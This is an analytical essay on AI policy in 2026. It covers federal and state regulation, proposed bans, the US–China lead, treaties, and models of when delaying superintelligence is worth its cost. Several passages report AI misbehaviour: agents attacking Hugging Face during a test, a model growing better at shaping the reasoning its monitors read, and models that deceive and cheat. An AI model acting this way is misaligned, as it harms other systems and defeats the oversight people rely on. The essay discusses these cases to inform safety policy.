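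In 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a step that none of the state laws allows. A government can therefore stop a model quickly if it has the legal power and wants to use it. However, export controls concern who gets access to a technology, so they are poorly suited to deciding when a developer may train a model or use it internally.

### Why does Washington prefer self-policing?

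Trump argues that unrestrained AI development is key to beating China. His administration cancelled earlier requirements that developers share safety test results with the federal government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

A better argument for self-policing is that legislatures are slow. Amodei, who wants binding rules, complains that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI may change completely. A company can rewrite a test overnight, though this also lets it weaken the test just as quickly. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team, says new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. He considers the Accord "no substitute for hard law".

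Voluntary promises have a poor record so far. Those that leading AI companies made under President Biden came with specific guidelines for testing and reporting, which the new Accord lacks. Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser, says self-regulation has consistently failed. She now helps run a nonprofit critical of the industry, but her view fits the incidents of 2026, which all happened while the companies were largely regulating themselves.

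The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and Baker Botts expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives. A new Super Intelligence Force, which includes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Large penalties from these efforts might make developers more careful, but they would punish past conduct. Neither effort would set how long a developer must wait before using its next model.

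### May states go further than Washington?

The administration has also tried to stop states from setting their own limits on AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, normally needs an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state laws alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

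Federal pressure can weaken or block state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill covering safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One local primary proves little about Republican voters in general, but supporting the bill evidently did not stop him from winning.

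Technology companies want one national standard because fifty sets of rules could be expensive and contradictory. Matt Schruers, who leads their trade group CCIA, said at a debate on 1 December that small businesses would suffer most, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His argument is stronger for rules on ordinary AI products than for rules on frontier developers, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are closely aligned and few small businesses will ever train a model with 10²⁶ calculations. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this figure depends on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

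The leading proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that is more protective than the federal one. Somebody would then have to decide what "more protective" means. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours and an audit every year, and a state required reports within 24 hours but an audit only every two years, each law would be stricter in one respect.

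Trahan's new version would also make companies disclose their use of recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This would give regulators information they would need to enforce a waiting period, but it would not impose one. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

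The midterm elections improved the prospects for regulation. From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would still need four Republican senators. With every member voting, overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republican senators. States can act sooner, and California's proposed cap on computing power for AI research would not need Trump's signature, though his administration might challenge it in court.

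### Who would write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation and said that the resulting state laws were harming start-ups. Ferguson's remark about "moat-digging" is a similar accusation.

The usual reply is that rules can be limited to the largest developers. At the speeds assumed earlier, a company would need 100,000 advanced chips for about a month to reach 10²⁶ calculations. Under New York's law, a start-up that builds its product on someone else's model does not count as a frontier developer. A well-funded newcomer that trained its own large model would have to publish basic information and report incidents, but would not face the heavier duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

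That reply counters the claim that safety laws crush small companies, but it doesn't address the worry that large companies will write weak rules for themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October 2026. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. A month later, Amodei asked for a law that would let regulators block models much more readily and leave states largely free to go further. Bullock suggests writing that law and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a good test of Amodei's sincerity.

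Self-policing is also open to capture, because under the Accord the companies set the standards themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers complained about unpublished federal rules. The rules followed a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies. Anyone who fears that big companies will use regulation against small ones should want the rules debated in public and voted on.

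A power to block models could also serve a president's interests rather than a company's. In October Trump wrote that the White House would regard anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". An official in such an administration might use a supposed safety problem as a pretext to block the model of a company that had annoyed the president. Amodei would limit the power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and add protections against favouritism. Courts would need to review decisions quickly, because a company could lose months waiting for an appeal.

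### Should the law ban superintelligence instead?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

| | Sanders and Casar | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
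| What happens at first | Advanced development pauses | Development continues, with a wait after major new models | Development continues up to agreed thresholds |
| Could superintelligence ever be legal? | No | Yes, if safety keeps up | Yes, as the limit rises |
| Who decides when to go on? | Congress and regulators | A qualified agency | Not specified |

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would spare regulators from having to decide whether each new model was "significantly" better than the last or whether its safeguards were good enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to make such judgements reliably. They fear that under Amodei's plan companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

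A permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellect would require someone to decide when a model had crossed that line. This would be hard because a model might beat every mathematician and still be worse than most people at running a restaurant. Depending on the definition, the ban could outlaw a useful mathematics model or allow one that could already outwit its regulators. A permanent ban also assumes that superintelligence could never be worth the risk, even after decades of safety research. People can accept the case for a pause without accepting that assumption.

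Neither Congress nor a U.S. state can pause development in China. If Chinese developers kept going, an American ban might only change where the first superintelligence was built.

### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months. Amodei similarly estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

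Open-weight models may be closer. In October 2025, Epoch put their average lag behind the best models at about three months. That December, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Epoch's two averages are hard to reconcile, because Chinese companies had published many of the strongest open-weight models. The averages probably depend a good deal on how one measures the lag.

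All these estimates compare models that the public can use. If American developers have much stronger models in-house, the real lead is larger, unless Chinese developers do too. The estimates also predate the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. And a model can match a rival on benchmarks but be much less reliable in ordinary work. The figures are good enough to show that the lead is probably months rather than years, but not good enough to decide how long a waiting period should be.

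Open-weight models are a problem even if China never overtakes the United States. Suppose American law requires every developer to block requests for help with a cyberattack. Six months later, a foreign company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and criminals remove its safeguards. The American rules would have given hospitals and banks six months to fix their systems, but they could not protect them after that. If American developers slowed down, the most dangerous abilities would arrive later, but open-weight models would also have time to catch up.

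### Slowing down within the lead

One answer is to slow down only as far as the lead allows. If American and Chinese developers were improving at the same rate and only the Americans slowed down, their lead would last for

lead ÷ cut in pace

With a seven-month lead and a cut of one third, for example, American developers would make eight months of progress in a year while Chinese developers made 12. The lead would fall to three months after one year and disappear after 21 months. The table uses Epoch's lowest, average and highest gaps, and assumes that research stops completely during each wait.

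| Wait after each 120-day generation | 4-month lead lasts | 7-month lead lasts | 14-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 38 months | 67 months | 134 months |
| 60 days | 12 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 90 days | 9 months | 16 months | 33 months |

Chinese developers might slow down as well, since they learn from American models. But thieves could end the American lead in a day by stealing the best model's weights.

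Judging by the table, fear of China is a weak reason to reject a waiting period of a few weeks, but a stronger reason to worry about a long one. Timing is also a problem. Amodei wants the extra time before models reach the most dangerous levels of capability, but if developers used up their lead early, they would be under the greatest pressure to hurry when those models arrived.

Export controls on chips could make the lead last longer. Amodei wants the United States to keep them while seeking cooperation with China on safety. But the government has applied them inconsistently. It agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, enough for nearly nine clusters of 100,000. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

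Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only in November 2026. Members of both parties now want to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, one proposal would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Even perfect controls would not stop Chinese researchers from finding ways to do more with the chips they have. Controls can give developers time for pacing, but an agreement would still be needed if safety research takes longer than the lead lasts.

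### Sabotage or a treaty?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose deterrence. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by physically attacking its data centres. Each country would know this and so hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think something like it already exists.

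Deterrence can work between rivals who don't trust each other, but only if they can see what the others are doing and roughly agree on what would provoke an attack. A missile launch is easy to detect, but a better training method can spread through a company without any change that a satellite could see. A country might therefore attack too late, or bomb a data centre that was only being used to answer customers' questions, which could start a war. The threat of attack may still give governments a reason to negotiate, since one that fears sabotage benefits from letting its rivals check that it is keeping to a limit.

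A treaty would replace that threat with agreed rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The proposed treaty among major governments is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not policymakers and offer the draft to illustrate the mechanisms that might be needed.

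A treaty like this would limit the size of training runs, track advanced chips and restrict some research. It would directly address the objection about China, because Chinese developers would have to stop too. But it would also have major drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose secrets. A body strong enough to police AI research everywhere could abuse its power. These drawbacks are easiest to accept for someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might prefer a narrower treaty that limited how fast AI developed, starting with chip counts and inspections.

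### What have China and the United States agreed?

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in May 2026, after a break since 2024. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The American side called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

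China's official position gives some support to advocates of an agreement. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI to remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. Beijing might therefore ask Washington to relax its chip controls in return for a limit on pace. American negotiators would find that trade difficult because China would still have the chips if the agreement collapsed.

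The new channel could nevertheless prevent a misunderstanding. If a swarm of American agents broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Washington could tell Chinese officials that it was an accident and help stop the agents. The Chinese officials would have more reason to believe them if the two governments had already used the channel for smaller incidents.

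## When is delay worth what it costs?

If advanced AI could cure diseases, delaying it would cost lives. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Suppose that AI would prevent every one of those deaths but might also cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. A year's delay costs 62 million lives. A cut of one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe saves 82 million on average. The delay therefore breaks even when

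cut in the chance of catastrophe = 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.75 percentage points

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a year's delay saves more lives among people alive today than it loses, as long as it brings the chance below 9.25%. A 60-day delay has to cut the chance by only about 0.12 percentage points. But if the chance starts at 0.5%, a year's delay loses more lives than it saves, even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

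The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI would prevent every death, but the people it saved would live only 10 more years, while a catastrophe would cost the average person 40 | 0.19 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths | 0.08 points |
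| AI would prevent every death, but a catastrophe would also prevent nine future lives for each person alive | 0.08 points |
| AI would prevent every death, and the delay adds 0.5 points of risk from other catastrophes | 1.25 points |

New treatments need clinical trials, so AI would not prevent many deaths in its first year. The time trials take affects when a delay harms people more than how much it harms them, because starting a year late delays every later cure by a year.

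Nine future lives per person is a low estimate if humanity could last for thousands of years. Anyone who gives future people much weight should accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, because a catastrophe would prevent all of those lives, while a year's delay would prevent few.

A badly managed delay could also make things worse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A government might exempt its military, or development might move to less careful countries. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one when it was needed. A temporary ban could become permanent.

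### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Launching it immediately, rather than never, then increases life expectancy if

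(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom also considers the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, because the choice is not simply between now and never. The table shows how long people should wait to maximise their life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
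|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These falls are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. The longest waits come when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because waiting helps little if research hardly advances, and a long wait is unnecessary if it advances very fast.

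Bostrom's assumptions imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + λ)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and λ is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With a life expectancy of 40 years, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%.

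But the real death rate is 0.75%, less than a third of Bostrom's figure. He spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years. At that lower rate, the same formula gives a launch threshold of 6% risk, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about 11 years. That estimate is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Even so, Bostrom's basic model greatly overstates the harm of short delays.

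The optimal wait also depends on what people value. In the same case, where a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's optimal wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people care about each year 3% less than the one before. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, they should not wait at all. If they also dislike gambling with the years they already expect to have, the optimal wait is 1.1 years.

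### Should developers hurry first and pause later?

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. If the system starts with a 20% risk, the best delay is 1.3 years. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment.

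Tests can improve on a fixed pause, because people can launch early if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. This favours limits based on evidence over those based only on dates.

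Bostrom's advice to hurry first and then pause is riskier than his main model suggests. That model assumes AI poses no danger before launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In another version of the model, the death rate doubles as soon as developers have the capability. This shortens the best pauses, but hurrying would bring the higher death rate forward. The advice also relies on a developer stopping just when its system has become most valuable. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, but notes that current leads are only a few months. For closely matched American and Chinese projects, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle.

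### Objections to counting only life-years

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive now, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

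In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on a remote chance of immortality. This is a fair criticism of the simplest version of the argument, in which the gamble is worth taking even if the chance of success is just 3%. Bostrom says in the same discussion that he would not defend caring only about existing people as the correct view, but that it may be part of a better one.

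Another reader pointed out that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help by giving better explanations, and that most people already don't understand the technology they use. Neither reply addresses the worry about human agency. His model would count an AI as a complete success if it kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years but made all their decisions. Someone who thinks permanent disempowerment would be nearly as bad as death should add its probability to the risk, which would justify a longer wait.

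People also have different interests in the timing. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may die during a delay that a healthy 20-year-old would easily survive. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off therefore favours an earlier launch. Under Häggström's demand for consent, the 85-year-old would have a vote but could not block a delay alone.

### How much risk is prosperity worth?

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from income instead of lifespan. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year that people use it. They should keep using it until

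value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States these are about $250,000 and $40,000 for the average person, which gives about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How long they should go on depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

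| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and people should not use the AI at all, whichever row applies. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off, so the table is not a forecast.

Longer lives change his answer much more than riches do. In another version, where AI carries a single risk at the start and γ is 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, they should accept up to 29%, even with growth of 10%. There is therefore little reason to take a large risk if AI is expected to bring mainly cheaper goods and services, but there may be a strong one if it is expected to double lifespans.

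Jones finds that concern for future people can increase the acceptable risk. In one example, AI doubles the lifespan of everyone alive and of every future generation, so someone who weighs all generations equally should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. This does not contradict the break-even table, because Jones compares having AI with never having it. A permanent ban would deny longer lives to every future generation, whereas a year's delay would deny them to very few people. Concern for future people is therefore a reason to get AI eventually, but not to hurry.

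Jones acknowledges that delaying AI may be best while safety research can still reduce the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction worse.

Houlden (2024) summarizes *The AI Dilemma* and extends it with a six-month pause that cuts AI's 1% yearly extinction risk by a tenth or a twentieth. The pause raises the value of the future by as much as 3.3% in some cases and lowers it by around 0.4% in others. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the pause cuts the risk by the full tenth or people care a lot about the future. Houlden warns against taking these numbers too literally.

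### Could a year or two make AI much safer?

We can't learn from any of these models how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal because researchers now have far more revealing AI models to study. He compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. His argument concerns only alignment research, though, and a pause in 2023 could still have given legislatures more time to prepare.

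Some evidence suggests that researchers can fix a fault once they have seen it. When OpenAI simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack, Astra never attacked surrounding systems. But Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the reasoning that monitors read. If new models become harder to monitor as quickly as researchers fix old faults, a year of research may not make AI any safer overall. This risk is a reason to slow capability development while safety research continues, but also to doubt, as Lifland does, that a year or two is enough.

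Nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, but Amodei's claim could be far too optimistic and still justify the delay. If AI would prevent every death, a two-year delay is justified when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% needs research to remove only 15% of the risk. If they put it at 1%, they should reject the delay on this count even if it removed all of the risk. The starting risk matters more in these two cases than how fast research reduces it.

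### What else would people do with the time?

Amodei also wants more time for public deliberation, which may take longer than a safety test. Illinois has already made independent audits compulsory, but they will not begin until 2028. American voters next elect a president and Congress in November 2028, so a one-year delay starting now would end before they could vote on how the government had handled AI. Häggström's worldwide majority would take longer still, since no institution could ask everyone.

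Retraining is slow too. Before a displaced office worker can start a two-year nursing course, a college has to find the teachers and money for an extra place. A 60-day waiting period would not be long enough for any of this. Many such waits could add up to a year or more, but the extra time would help only if governments and colleges started work at the beginning.

### Would AI leap ahead when a pause ended?

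Chips and training methods could keep improving during a pause on training stronger models. Bostrom warns that developers could use all of these improvements at once when the pause ended. AI might then advance explosively, and people would have had no chance to learn from the weaker models in between.

Suppose better chips and methods together let developers put four times as much effective computing power into a model each year. After a two-year pause, the next model could use 16 times as much as the last one. If developers instead advanced at half speed, the computing power in their models would double each year, reaching four times the original level after two years. People would see several models along the way and could find some of their faults.

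This is the main advantage of pacing over a complete halt, but pacing does not remove the jump entirely. In the example, after two years at half speed, developers have access to four times as much effective computing power as they are using. If the limit ended overnight, they could make a full year's normal progress in one step. A regulator could avoid this by raising the limit gradually, for example by letting each new model use at most twice as much computing power as the last and testing it before allowing the next.

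Slowing the supply of chips would also leave less computing power in reserve, but better methods would keep increasing what developers could do with it. If those methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take one chip after 11 years. Bostrom worries that a long pause could last until people can run dangerous models on ordinary computers. A very slow pace would have the same problem, because by then an inspector who counted the chips in large data centres would miss most of the computers that could run such models.
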